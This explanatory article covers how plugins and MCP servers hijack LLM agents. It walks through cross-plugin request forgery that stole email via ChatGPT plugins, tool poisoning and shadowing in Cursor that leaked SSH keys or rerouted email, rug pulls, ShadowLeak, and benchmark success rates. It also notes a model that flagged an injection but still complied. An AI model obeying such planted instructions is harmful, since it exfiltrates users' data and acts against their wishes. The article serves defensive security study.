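# How Plugin Vulnerabilities Let Untrusted Code Redirect an LLM Agent

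## How an agent loads plugins and decides what to do next

A large language model (LLM) takes text as input and produces text. An LLM agent combines such a model with an ordinary program, the host application, which runs the model in a loop, carrying out the actions it requests and returning the results. Coding assistants work this way, as do chat clients that can search the web or send email. Many of them also accept plugins, third-party extensions that connect the agent to services such as a calendar or a company database. The host application holds the user's permissions (files, logged-in accounts, network access), but the user has often never heard of the plugin's author.

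In an LLM agent, the model chooses each step while the task is under way, whereas a conventional program calls its components in an order that a programmer set in advance. The model bases its choices partly on text that plugins supply, so a malicious or faulty plugin can change what the agent does next, including what it does with other plugins.

### The loop

The unit of action is a tool, a single function that the model can ask the host application to run. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the company's documentation for its Claude models, gives the sequence for tools that run on the developer's side:

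1. The host sends the model the user's message together with a list of tools. Each entry has a name, a description and a list of arguments.
2. The model replies with a structured request that names a tool and gives values for its arguments.
3. The host runs the tool.
4. The host sends the model a new message containing the earlier conversation, the model's own request and the tool's output.
5. The model either requests another call, in which case the host repeats the cycle, or writes its final answer.

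The model does not run tools itself, and it never receives a tool's code, only its description and argument list at the start and its output at the end. Everything the model receives in a given round is usually called its context. The host resends the earlier conversation every round, so a sentence that a plugin returned in the first round is still in the model's context in the tenth.

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives an example in which a user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in a file. The model first requests a test run, and the output lists three failures. It then reads the source and test files, edits the source, and runs the tests again. When they pass, it answers in plain text and the loop ends. Nobody specified the order of these steps. The model chose each one based on the output before it, so different output would have led to different calls.

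The host can check a model's tool call before the tool runs. Developers can approve some tools in advance, block others, or require the user's consent. If the host refuses a call, the model receives the refusal as though it were the tool's output and typically tries another approach.

Many hosts obtain their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. The host requests a list of tools from a program called an MCP server, which returns their definitions. *Tools* (2026), the current MCP specification page, gives the example of a weather lookup with a one-line description and a single argument, the location. Agents usually connect to several servers. MCP's *Architecture overview* explains that the host fetches the tools from all connected servers and combines them into one registry for the model. Descriptions by unrelated authors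 therefore appear in the same context, and one author's description can refer to another author's tool.

The specification recommends that a human always be able to deny a call, but a host that runs calls without asking still conforms.

### Control flow

Security researchers have borrowed the term "control flow" from conventional programming. *Les Dissonances* (Li, Cui and colleagues, Network and Distributed System Security Symposium, 2026), a paper on helper tools that insert themselves into other tools' work, defines an agent's control flow as the order in which it executes individual tools during a task.

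Their model of the process has two operations. Each tool *t* has a description *d*, an implementation *f* and arguments *arg*. Let D be the set of all descriptions and Sᵢ the agent's context at step *i*. The agent first selects one or more tools,

Tᵢ = select(Sᵢ, D),

and then executes them,

sᵢ = exec(Tᵢ, Sᵢ),

where sᵢ is the output. The agent adds that output to its context, and the next selection starts from the enlarged context.

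Here, control flow means which tools an agent runs, in what order, and with what arguments. Arguments are included because changing them can be enough to redirect the agent. For example, if an agent looks up a colleague's address and then sends a message, an attacker can receive the message by changing only the recipient, without altering the order of the two calls. Control-flow hijacking means causing the agent to run tools, or to use an order or arguments, that the user's task did not call for.

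Third parties supply much of what the two formulas describe. Plugin authors write the descriptions of their own tools in D and the code for the implementation *f*. The context Sᵢ starts with the user's request and the host's instructions, but it fills up with plugin output as the task proceeds.

### What each form of plugin supplies

Plugins differ in whether they put text in front of the model, code on the user's machine, or both.

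| Form | Text for the model | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Framework tool | Name, description, arguments, output | Runs as part of the agent program |
| MCP server, local | Tool definitions, output, sometimes general instructions | Runs on the user's machine |
| MCP server, remote | The same | Runs on the provider's machine |
| Skill | Name, description, written instructions, further files, script output | Optional scripts, run wherever the host runs commands |
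| Hook | None needed | Runs at a fixed point of the loop |

A framework tool is a component for a library, such as LangChain, that developers use to build agents. In code, it is a class with a name, a description, an argument list and an entry function that performs the tool's task. The model receives the name, description and argument list, and the developer's program runs the entry function.

A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server can be a process that the host launches on the user's computer or a remote service on the internet. It supplies much the same text in both cases. According to the type definitions in the official MCP software kit, a server can send general usage instructions as well as tool definitions and results. The host may add those usage instructions to the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the conversation).

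Skills, also from Anthropic, appeared in October 2025. A skill is a folder with a file of written instructions and, optionally, scripts and reference material. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes three stages of loading. At startup, the agent reads the name and description of every installed skill into the system prompt. When the model judges a skill relevant to the user's request, the agent reads the full instructions. The agent opens further files or runs a script only if those instructions call for it. The script's source code never enters the context, so the model receives what the script printed but no record of what else it did.

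A hook is a command that the host runs automatically at a set moment, such as before each tool call, without the model requesting it. According to Anthropic's guide to the agent loop, a hook can intercept, modify or block a tool call before it runs. A hook's author therefore has considerable power over the agent, even without adding any text to its context.

### Influencing the choice, or running code beneath it

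A plugin can hijack control flow during either selection or execution. It can influence selection by putting text in the context that leads the model to request the wrong call. It can also run code at the layer where the host executes calls, changing what happens regardless of what the model requested.

The text route depends on prompt injection, in which the model follows text from an untrusted source as if it were an instruction from the user. In *indirect* prompt injection, the attacker has no access to the system and plants the text somewhere the system will read it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025), gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. One candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model complies.

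David C's title compares prompt injection to an older attack on databases, in which someone types a fragment of a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the user's data separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. He argues that LLMs have no equivalent, because an LLM only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far and does not inherently distinguish an instruction from a passage that merely contains one. Training the model to prioritise real instructions and marking untrusted passages both help, but neither creates a boundary between instructions and data. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way programmers can eliminate the database attack. This is his judgement about how current models work, and he does not present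 it as a proof.

David C prefers to describe the model as a confused deputy, an established term for a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. Software engineers can usually fix a confused deputy by making it check who is making the request. He calls LLMs "inherently confusable" because they cannot make that check reliably. The damage an attacker can do through an agent depends on the agent's tools, and he equates it with the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to them.

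Li, Wu and colleagues say MCP partly separates data from instructions, because the model must fill in typed arguments rather than simply follow free text. This seems to do little to protect control flow. An argument list can require an email's recipient to be a string, but an attacker's address is also a string, and the tool descriptions are still free text.

The code route needs no prompt injection and often doesn't need the agent as a deputy. A local plugin that runs with the user's privileges can read the user's files or open network connections directly. If it only copies files off the machine, it bypasses the agent's control flow without altering it. It alters the control flow when it rewrites a requested call or returns a false result that the model uses to choose its next request. A false result leads from the code route into the text route, because the plugin's code produces text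 that misleads the model. Injected text can also lead to the code route by causing a model to request a shell command.

### A date formatter in an agent with email

For example, an agent might have two plugins. The first has one tool, which converts a date to a standard format. The second has a tool for searching the user's mailbox and another for sending messages. The user pastes in three delivery dates and asks for them in a uniform format. Without an attack, the agent calls the date tool and answers the user without using either email tool.

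The formatter can redirect the agent through the text of its description, which falsely claims that the tool needs the user's regional settings, that recent emails contain them, and that an optional argument exists to receive them. Putting an injection in a tool's description is called tool poisoning. The model reads the description alongside the user's request. If the model accepts the claim, it requests a mailbox search, which the host runs with the user's login. Once the emails are in the context, the model calls the formatter and copies their text into the optional argument. The host delivers that text to the plugin author's code, and the user still gets three correctly formatted dates.

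Every component worked as designed in this run. The formatter had no access to the mailbox, but the agent did and used it on the formatter's behalf. The attack may not always succeed, because models differ in how readily they follow such text. Li, Wu and colleagues note that reported behaviour varies across models even under the same attack.

The false claim could also arrive later, in the tool's output. Under the MCP specification, a host should pass a tool's execution errors to the model so that it can correct its request and try again. The specification lists a date in the wrong format as one such error. An error message from a date formatter can therefore legitimately contain corrective advice, and a malicious formatter can put its injection in the same message.

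An attack can also work **through the plugin's code**. Suppose the date plugin's description is accurate and its entry function does format dates, but the function also reads the email plugin's stored login from the disk and uses it to send mail. The model requests the formatting calls and receives correct results, and the record of the conversation contains nothing else. This attack bypasses the agent's control flow. In a variant that changes the control flow, the date plugin comes in a package that also installs a hook. A week later, the user asks the agent to email a contract to a colleague. The model specifies the right recipient, but the hook substitutes another address, and the host sends the contract there.

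Precautions that work against one version can miss the other. The MCP specification recommends showing the user a tool's inputs before the call is sent, and a user who looked would probably notice several emails in a field of a date formatter. But those inputs would not show that a function opens a login file by itself. If the formatter runs on a remote server, its code receives only the arguments the host sends and cannot read the user's disk, but its descriptions and results still reach the model.

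### Who the attacker is

The plugin's author can use both routes from the start, because the author writes both the text and the code. In Li, Wu and colleagues' threat model for skills, the attacker can publish under any identity, because no marketplace requires a verified one, but cannot force anyone to install the skill. Developers may not need much persuasion, since frameworks let them import tools in bundles. Li, Cui and colleagues point out this practice and note that LangChain's documentation recommends importing a whole toolkit over picking individual tools. The Gmail toolkit, for instance, contains five tools. A developer can therefore add a malicious tool to an agent without ever reading its description.

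Someone who takes over a legitimate plugin, for example by stealing the author's password, gains the same control, along with the plugin's existing users. Li, Wu and colleagues observe that approval applies to a skill's identity rather than to a particular version of its contents, so an altered skill runs under the approval users gave the original. MCP also allows a server's tool list to change over time. A change that makes a plugin malicious after approval is known as a rug pull. An author who was honest at first, or appeared to be, can carry one out without any theft.

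The remaining attacker controls only data that an honest plugin fetches. Suppose the date formatter looks up public holidays on a website that anyone can edit. The attacker adds a paragraph to the page, and the plugin returns it with the holidays, so it enters the context as tool output. This is called indirect prompt injection. The attacker can normally influence the agent only through this text, unless a flaw in the plugin causes it to run fetched data as code. However, the attacker does not need anyone to install anything, and a reviewer who examined the plugin's description and code would find nothing wrong.

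## ChatGPT plugins in 2023: one plugin's data triggers another plugin

OpenAI added plugins to ChatGPT in March 2023. Its launch post, *ChatGPT plugins*, described them as tools designed "with safety as a core principle". A plugin consisted of a manifest, which gave its name and description, and a specification of the requests that ChatGPT could send to the developer's server. The plugin's code ran on that server, not on the user's computer. ChatGPT itself decided when to call a plugin. According to a guide by MIT Sloan, users could enable up to three plugins in a session. All the enabled plugins shared one conversation.

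### From a web page to a mailbox

The security researcher Johann Rehberger first noticed the problem with a plugin for the travel company Expedia. He had ChatGPT open a web page, and text on the page caused it to search for flights through the Expedia plugin, which the user had not asked for. The search wasted only some time and computation. Rehberger writes in *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*, on his blog Embrace The Red, that he then looked for a more powerful plugin and found Zapier's, which could read a user's email, Google Drive and Slack messages. Users granted it access through OAuth, a standard that lets one service use a person's account on another without receiving the password.

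His demonstration of May 2023 went as follows:

1. Rehberger placed instructions for the model on a web page.
2. A user who had enabled both Zapier and WebPilot, a browsing plugin, asked ChatGPT to open the page.
3. WebPilot returned the text of the page, and the instructions entered the model's context as tool output.
4. The model called the Zapier plugin and retrieved the user's latest email.
5. It summarised the email in 20 words, encoded the summary for use in a web address, and appended it to an address that Rehberger controlled.
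6. It called WebPilot again to open that address, which delivered the summary to Rehberger's server.

The page also contained instructions to print almost nothing and not to ask the user for permission. In *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen* (19 May 2023), the programmer Simon Willison called the attack the first working proof of concept he had seen of an injection that extracted private data through ChatGPT plugins.

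The user's request needed one tool call, but ChatGPT made three. The injected text made ChatGPT call an extra tool, set the order of the calls, and put private data in the last call's argument. WebPilot and Zapier both worked as intended. An attacker would only have needed to be able to add text to the page, even if someone else owned it. Rehberger's demonstration shows that the chain could work, but he gave no success rate.

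### The missing check

Rehberger called the attack cross-plugin request forgery. Text that the model reads through one plugin makes it call another plugin with the user's authority, in a call the user did not want. He took the name from cross-site request forgery, an older attack on websites in which someone logged in to one site visits a malicious page on another. The page makes the browser send a request to the first site, the browser automatically attaches the user's login, and the site treats the request as the user's own. Rehberger's example is a page that changes the firewall settings of the visitor's home router. Both the browser in the older attack and ChatGPT in Rehberger's attack acted as confused deputies.

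Websites commonly block forged requests by putting a secret random value in their own forms and rejecting requests that lack it. A malicious page cannot read the value, so it cannot include it in a request. Zapier had no such evidence of where a call originated, because its server received an authorised request from ChatGPT whether the user or a stranger's web page had prompted it. ChatGPT could not reliably have identified the source either, because a model does not dependably separate instructions from data, as David C argued.

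OpenAI could still have made ChatGPT stop before the second plugin ran. Rehberger recommended that one plugin not be able to invoke another by default, especially for high-stakes operations, and that ChatGPT show users which plugin it was about to call and what data it would send. He also suggested isolating the component that reads untrusted text.

Zapier acted first by adding a confirmation step that required the user to authenticate. An ordinary confirmation link in the chat would have been too weak, because an attacker could have used injected text to make ChatGPT open it.

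### Chat with Code and the confirmation rule

OpenAI then published a rule that it would reject any plugin that did not ask for the user's confirmation before taking an action. Rehberger doubted that reviewers were enforcing it. For Embrace The Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities*, he collected the metadata of all 445 approved plugins and found that 51 used OAuth, which suggested that they could act in a user's account or read personal data. He tried a few and found more that were vulnerable to cross-plugin request forgery. He did not report how many plugins were vulnerable, and the 51 that used OAuth were not necessarily all exploitable.

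Chat with Code, one of the vulnerable plugins, connected ChatGPT to GitHub, where programmers store their projects. In Rehberger's demonstration, a malicious web page made ChatGPT switch the user's private projects to public. The same flaw let a page create projects or steal private code. He wrote that he had contacted OpenAI about such problems at least four times over several months and received little response.

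A Reddit user reported that ChatGPT had posted an issue (an entry in a project's list of problems and tasks) to GitHub without being asked, apparently by accident, in a conversation with the plugins Chat with Code and Link Reader enabled. The incident reached the front page of the forum Hacker News. A few hours later, OpenAI removed Chat with Code because it didn't require confirmation, as Rehberger reported in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store*.

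Confirmation would have given the user a chance to stop the changes on GitHub, but it would have done less to prevent the theft of email. Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner (2024), in *LLM Platform Security*, say OpenAI required confirmation for requests that might alter user data. Reading an email or opening a web page doesn't alter user data, so under the rule as they describe it, every call in the May demonstration could have run without confirmation.

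Rehberger pointed out the same gap. Browsers normally prevent a malicious page from reading the reply to a forged request, so attackers mostly use cross-site request forgery to make changes on a site. In ChatGPT, the reply entered the same conversation as the attacker's instructions, and the model could forward it to the attacker.

A confirmation step also has to run outside the model's control, since the model may be following an instruction not to ask. It has to show the user the real destination and data, and the user has to read them, which is less likely when there are many prompts (approval fatigue). Even a well-built confirmation prompt doesn't fix the underlying flaw, because the model has already chosen the attacker's call and only the user can still refuse it. OpenAI's rule also left each developer to build the prompt. Iqbal and colleagues cite information that a single reviewer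 handled all published plugins.

### What a study of the store found

Rehberger had looked for plugins that an outsider could exploit. Iqbal and colleagues asked more broadly how plugins, users and the platform could attack one another. They started with attacks known from the web, phones and smart-home devices, then added others based on what each party could do. To check this list, they read the manifests and specifications of 268 plugins in OpenAI's store on 6 June 2023, and of a few later ones. When a plugin looked capable of an attack, they installed it and tried the relevant function in ChatGPT. They revised the list as they went.

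The resulting taxonomy has sixteen attacker goals, grouped by who attacks whom. These are the goals for which the largest numbers of plugins showed a risky capability, together with the smaller groups that bear on control flow:

| Parties | Attacker's goal | Plugins |
|---|---|---|
| Plugin and user | Manipulate the user | 37 |
| Plugin and user | Harvest the user's data | 35 |
| Plugin and user | Take over the user's account elsewhere | 27 |
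| Plugin and platform | Take over the ChatGPT session | 6 |
| Plugin and plugin | Capture all requests on a topic | 14 |
| Plugin and plugin | Capture requests meant for another plugin | 12 |
| Plugin and plugin | Influence requests to another plugin | 2 |

Iqbal and colleagues stress that a risky capability could result from a bug, a vague interface or poor practice, so the counts do not show that the developers were malicious. The researchers attacked no one, and they decided against submitting a malicious plugin to test OpenAI's review because it might have harmed users.

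Several of their examples nevertheless show real plugins changing what ChatGPT did. AMZPRO helped sellers write product descriptions for Amazon, and its own plugin description told ChatGPT always to reply in English. With AMZPRO enabled, ChatGPT answered in English for the rest of the session, even when the user wrote in another language and never used the plugin. Lexi Shopper, a shopping plugin, had the word "Amazon" in its description, and ChatGPT sent it requests for Amazon products even when the user had not asked for a third-party service.

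A third example involved two plugins that could both shop at the beauty retailer Tira. One came from Tira and the other, Jio, from an outside company. When a user had enabled both and specified Tira, ChatGPT called Jio. This required no injected command. The overlap between the plugins' descriptions was apparently enough to send the user's request to the wrong company, which makes it hard to distinguish a hijack from an ordinary selection error.

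Rehberger's web page fits the taxonomy only loosely. The taxonomy's attackers are plugins, users and the platform, or an outsider who has compromised one of them. Rehberger compromised none of them, and WebPilot passed on what it had read on his page. The closest entry is a plugin that influences requests to another, for example by triggering it, and Iqbal and colleagues counted only two plugins there. That count is a poor guide to how many plugins Rehberger's method could have reached, because they were looking at what the plugins themselves might do.

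Both lines of work point to the same cause, which is that all plugins operated in a single conversation. This let them cooperate on tasks such as booking a flight and a hotel, but it also exposed each plugin to text from the others. Iqbal and colleagues proposed separating plugins and defining how they may exchange information. OpenAI replied that the issues did not pose a security risk to the platform. The researchers disagreed, and reported that at least one plugin's developer had also raised its issue with OpenAI, which could have fixed it but did not.

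### Account flaws that left the model alone

Salt Labs, the research division of Salt Security, published three further vulnerabilities in March 2024. These worked differently from the earlier ones, though press coverage often treated them as part of the same problem. According to SecurityWeek, two involved errors in OAuth and the third gave access to accounts through a plugin for GitHub.

The first vulnerability was in ChatGPT itself. If a user clicked a crafted link, an attacker could install a malicious plugin on the user's account without the user's confirmation, and the user's messages could then reach the attacker. The second was in PluginLab, a framework for building plugins. According to Salt Security, PluginLab did not properly authenticate users, so an attacker could submit someone else's user ID and obtain a code representing that person. The attacker could then use the code to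 access the victim's GitHub account through AskTheCode, a plugin built with PluginLab. The third let an attacker use a crafted link to take over an account associated with a plugin, which Salt demonstrated on Charts by Kesem AI.

None of these attacks depended on the model choosing the wrong tool. The PluginLab framework did not check identities properly, so it issued a code that let the attacker reach the victim's GitHub account through AskTheCode without the victim clicking anything. The installation flaw comes closest to control-flow hijacking, because a plugin installed that way could later have supplied text to redirect the model, but the installation itself was a traditional forged web request. Programmers know how to fix such errors, and the companies did so in the months after Salt reported them in the summer of 2023. TechTarget reported that Salt's researchers saw no evidence that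 anyone had exploited the flaws.

### Custom GPTs, connectors and the return of plugins

By then OpenAI was phasing out plugins. In November 2023 it had announced custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users could configure for a purpose. Zapier told its users they could not start new conversations with its plugin from 19 March 2024 and could continue existing ones only until 9 April. According to Techopedia's *The End of ChatGPT Plugins*, OpenAI said GPTs offered everything plugins had. GPTs connected to outside services through "Actions", which Iqbal and colleagues describe as similar in structure to plugins.

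In 2025, OpenAI introduced connectors, which let ChatGPT search a user's accounts at services such as Google Drive, and researchers soon repeated Rehberger's attack in new forms. In Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* (2025), the injection was tiny white text in a document. When a user uploaded the document and asked for a summary, ChatGPT instead searched the user's Google Drive for access keys and put them in the address of an image. The user's chat window sent the keys out when it loaded the image. OpenAI already checked image addresses before images loaded, but the researchers found one that passed the check.

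*ShadowLeak* (2025), by the security company Radware, resembles the 2023 attack even more closely. Radware sent an email with hidden instructions to a mailbox connected to ChatGPT. When the user asked for a summary of the inbox, ChatGPT collected personal details from other emails and opened a web address containing them. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the user's employer had no traffic to inspect. The mailbox supplied both the injection and the private data, whereas in 2023 the injection came through a browsing plugin and the data through another plugin. A simple version worked about half the time. Radware says the success rate rose considerably when the text looked like an urgent compliance task, but gives no figure.

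OpenAI fixed ShadowLeak in early August 2025, according to ThaiCERT's *"ShadowLeak" Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025). Radware reported another injection attack, ZombieAgent, the next month. It could leak data from Gmail, Outlook, Google Drive or GitHub, and OpenAI fixed it in mid-December, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*. Radware and Zenity both sell security products and have an interest in dramatic findings, but OpenAI confirmed ShadowLeak. The sequence suggests that each fix blocked a particular attack, while the model could still follow instructions in the data it read.

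AgentForger, a July 2026 flaw, more closely resembles Salt's installation flaw. A manipulated link could create a new agent under an employee's account with the employee's existing app permissions, according to The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent*.

OpenAI has since brought back the name "plugin". *Plugins in ChatGPT* uses it for a bundle that can contain skills, connected apps or both, and ChatGPT uses installed plugins automatically when they seem relevant. The platform now largely handles confirmation, as Rehberger had asked. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes approval cards that show the app and the proposed action, and settings that range from asking every time to allowing everything. Under "Allow read actions", ChatGPT asks before it changes anything but reads from connected accounts without asking. With that setting, the user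 gets no prompt at the step where the 2023 attack fetched the email, and depends on OpenAI's other protections to stop its contents from being sent elsewhere.

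## Poisoned tool descriptions in the Model Context Protocol

Rehberger's attack on ChatGPT began when a browsing plugin fetched his text during a task. An MCP server can supply text earlier, because the host loads the server's tool descriptions before the user asks for anything. In tool poisoning, an attacker writes a prompt injection into one of these descriptions, where it can influence every task that follows.

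MCP sets no limit on the length of a tool's description and no rules for its content. A tool's arguments can also have descriptions. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, read the code of eleven frameworks for building agents, including LangChain, which loads descriptions at run time. All eleven passed the descriptions to the model without checking them.

Users normally see much less of a tool's description than the model does. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (Rashidi, 2026) describes how the host usually displays the tools once, when it asks the user to approve the server, and then sends their descriptions to the model on every turn. The approval window may show only the tools' names or a shortened description. The host's code displays a description and sends it to the model in separate operations,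 and MCP does not require the two texts to match.

Unlike a web page, a tool description is supposed to guide the model's choices. A legitimate description might include an instruction to list a folder before opening a file in it. The model therefore has some reason to treat any instruction in a description as part of how the tool works.

### Two experiments with Cursor

The name "tool poisoning" comes from *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025), in which the security company Invariant Labs described two experiments on Cursor, a popular coding assistant.

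For one experiment, Invariant wrote a tool that added two numbers and also took a text argument labelled as a side note. In the tool's description, the company wrote that the tool would not work unless the agent first read Cursor's MCP configuration file and passed its contents in the side note. It also included a request for the user's SSH key (a file used to log in to other computers) and an instruction to distract the user with an explanation of addition. When Invariant ran the tool, Cursor's agent read the files and sent their contents to the malicious server. The configuration file often holds credentials for other MCP servers, so one call to the tool could expose several accounts.

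Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but the confirmation window showed a simplified tool name and hid most of the input. Even the expanded view left out the key.

In the other experiment, Invariant connected Cursor to two servers. A trusted server had a tool for sending email, and a malicious one again had an addition tool. This time the addition tool's description included an instruction that every email, supposedly for technical reasons, had to go to a particular address, with the real recipient named in the body. When the user asked the agent to email a specific recipient, it sent the message to the attacker's address instead. The agent did not mention the change, which was visible only in the tool call's arguments.

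The addition tool's description was enough to change how the agent used another author's email tool, even if the agent never called the addition tool. This is known as tool shadowing. The malicious server's code does not have to run during the task, so sandboxing that code would not stop the redirection. A log of the tools used would list only the trusted email tool.

Invariant, which sells security software for agents, showed each attack with screenshots but gave no success rates. Other researchers have since measured the same kinds of attack on many models.

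### Changing the description after approval

A server can also carry out a rug pull by poisoning a harmless description after the user has approved it. An MCP server can send a notification that its tools have changed. Rashidi explains that this notification prompts the host to fetch the tool list again but does not require it to renew the user's consent. A dishonest server can also skip the notification and wait for the host's next request.

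*Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems* (Willison, 2025) describes a demonstration in which Invariant combined a rug pull with shadowing. The agent could access the user's WhatsApp account through one server, and a second server offered a "fact of the day" tool. After the tool was approved, the second server changed the tool's description to an instruction about WhatsApp messages. The agent then sent the next message to the attacker's number with the user's earlier messages attached. Blank space pushed the stolen text past the visible edge of Cursor's confirmation window, which hid its horizontal scrollbar by default.

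Microsoft published a business example on 30 June 2026. It is a constructed scenario, and the company names no victim. A finance team has built an agent in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making agents, to answer questions about suppliers' invoices. The agent connects to the company's database of approved suppliers, to Outlook, and to an outside MCP server that checks bank details. The team's service owner approved the outside server, but nobody carried out a separate security review. The attack has four phases:

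1. A developer of the outside server releases an update. The tool's name and the summary that users see stay the same, but the description now contains an instruction to retrieve the last thirty unpaid invoices, summarise them and attach the summary to each check. The description presents this as a requirement for detecting fraud.
2. The agent receives the new description. In configurations where a changed description does not trigger a new approval, the instruction takes effect at once.
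3. An analyst asks a routine question about one supplier. The agent collects the invoices with the analyst's permissions and sends the summary to the outside server along with the bank details.
4. The server returns a plausible "validated" result and forwards the summary to the attacker.

The agent has made an extra database query and added an argument to a call the analyst needed. Each step looks legitimate on its own, because the analyst has access to the invoices and the company has approved the server. Microsoft writes that attackers used such techniques against a growing range of company agents in 2026, but it gives no cases or numbers.

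### How often models follow the text

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *MCPTox*, built a benchmark from 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools. For each test they added a poisoned tool to a server's own tools, gave the model an ordinary request and recorded the calls it requested. They counted an attack as successful only if the model requested a *legitimate* tool to carry out the harmful action. They tested three forms of attack:

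| What the user asks for | What the poisoned description does | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| The poisoned tool's supposed function, such as the time | Makes the model read a private file first | 36.7% |
| A related task, such as creating a file | Sets a rule that the model must read a login key before any file operation | 26.7% |
| A task for a legitimate tool, such as sending an email | Changes an argument, such as the recipient | 46.7% |

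Changing an argument worked best. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is harder for models to detect because the requested tool is still the one the user needs.

Across 20 model settings, the average attack success rate was 36.5%, ranging from 5.1% for Qwen3-14b with its reasoning mode off to 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini. Models rarely refused. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at less than 3%. Most failures occurred because the model ignored the poisoned text. In 18.9% of failures, the model tried to call the poisoned tool itself. The benchmark counts these cases as failed attacks even though the description changed the control flow, so the success rates understate how often the text had an effect.

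The number of test cases is unclear. Wang and colleagues give 1,312, but their breakdown by form of attack adds up to 1,497, and *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) gives 1,348.

Prompt injections written for tool output may not work as tool poisoning, where the attack is in a tool's description. Wang and colleagues took attacks that another benchmark delivers in tool output and put them in descriptions. Against Qwen3-8b with reasoning on, the moved attacks succeeded in 0.1% of tests, compared with 41.8% for attacks written for descriptions. The model receives a tool's description at the start, along with many others, whereas the tool's output is the newest text in the context. Wang and colleagues therefore think a poisoned description has to specify when the model should act and give a plausible reason for acting.

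*MCP-ITP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, January 2026) automates the search for text that poisons a tool description. It studies implicit tool poisoning, in which the agent never calls the poisoned tool. Instead, the tool's description leads the agent to call a legitimate tool with greater privileges in place of the one that the user's request needs. For example, when the user asks to read a file, the agent may use the server's own file-writing tool to overwrite a login key.

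The search treats the poisoned text *S* as something to optimise. Let q₁, …, q_m be sample requests, T the legitimate tools, t_S the poisoned tool with text *S*, and *g* the tool the attacker wants the model to call. The aim is to find the text that maximises

(1/m) Σᵢ 1[M(qᵢ, T ∪ {t_S}) = g],

where M is the tool that a test model selects, and the term in brackets counts as 1 when the model selects *g* and 0 otherwise. One language model writes candidate texts, a second tries to recognise them as malicious, and a third plays the victim. The results guide the next round of candidates. The attacker needs no access to the internals of the victim's model or to the user's actual requests.

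The optimised descriptions had their highest success rate, 84.2%, against GPT-3.5-turbo, which was already old. MCPTox's descriptions succeeded in 48.2% of tests against that model. The success rate rose by more than ten percentage points in eight of the twelve model settings, but barely changed for DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. None of the tested models dates from 2026.

### Results for newer models

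Shaikh and Montaruli ran 45 attack scenarios on 18 models in July 2026. They tested each model through the eleven frameworks and through OpenAI's API without a framework, for a total of 9,720 combinations. Unlike Wang and colleagues, they had the agents run their tool calls. They planted a secret in the agent's files and set up a server to record anything the agent sent out.

The attacks succeeded in 22.9% of valid runs, but the successes varied in severity. Of the 2,113 successes, 255 delivered the secret to the recording server, and 487 contacted the server without sending the secret. In the rest, the agent ran a call that served the attack, such as reading the planted file or calling a dummy tool on the malicious server, but nothing reached the recording server.

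The models differed far more than the frameworks did:

| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| GLM-5 | 24.3% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 44.1% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

More capable models are no longer easier to attack in general, although Wang and colleagues concluded in 2025 that they often were. Anthropic's newest models in the table resisted nearly all the attacks, while its older Sonnet 4.5 failed in about one run in seven. Mistral's newer model did worse than its predecessor, Mistral Large 2, failing in 43.7% of runs compared with 21.6%. Shaikh and Montaruli think the most plausible explanation for these differences is how much each company has trained its models to resist attacks.

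The two benchmarks are not directly comparable. DeepSeek-R1 had an average rate of 70.9% in MCPTox and 3.6% here, so the scenarios and test set-up evidently affect the results a great deal. The low rates for the newest models apply only to known attacks. Shaikh and Montaruli took their scenarios from published techniques and used the same text for every model, rather than optimising it against each one as Li, Wang and colleagues had done. They note that some models may have seen similar attacks in training.

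In four of Claude Sonnet 5's ten failures, the model described the text as a prompt injection but still made the tool call the attacker wanted. Claude Fable 5's attack success rate is uncertain because its provider's content filter blocked some runs before the model produced any output. Shaikh and Montaruli excluded those runs, and counting them as successful attacks would raise the rate to 13.5%.

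No framework had a deliberate defence against poisoned descriptions, and nine of the twelve configurations had rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. Pydantic AI did better, at 16.6%, because it rejects a second tool with a name already in use. AG2 had the lowest rate, 4.6%, because its design means it rarely completes the outgoing call that an attack needs. Shaikh and Montaruli warn against treating AG2 as secure, since the model still requests the malicious call.

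### Requests from the server to the model

A server's text can also reach the model through sampling, an MCP feature that lets a server ask the host to run a prompt on the host's model and return the answer. A legitimate server might use this to summarise a long document without paying for its own model.

The server writes the messages in a sampling request and can give them the role "user", which normally marks what the person typed. According to *Breaking the Protocol* (2026), the MCP specification permits this and doesn't require hosts to distinguish such messages from the user's own. The paper's survey of Claude Desktop, Cursor and Continue found that none of them visibly marks sampling messages.

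A poisoned description has to attract the model's attention among many others, whereas a sampling request can reach the model in the same form as a real user's instruction, with no label to distinguish it. How much harm an attacker could do also depends on whether the host supports sampling, which is optional, and on what the model can access while it answers, including whether it can call tools.

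### Tools that a web page changes during a task

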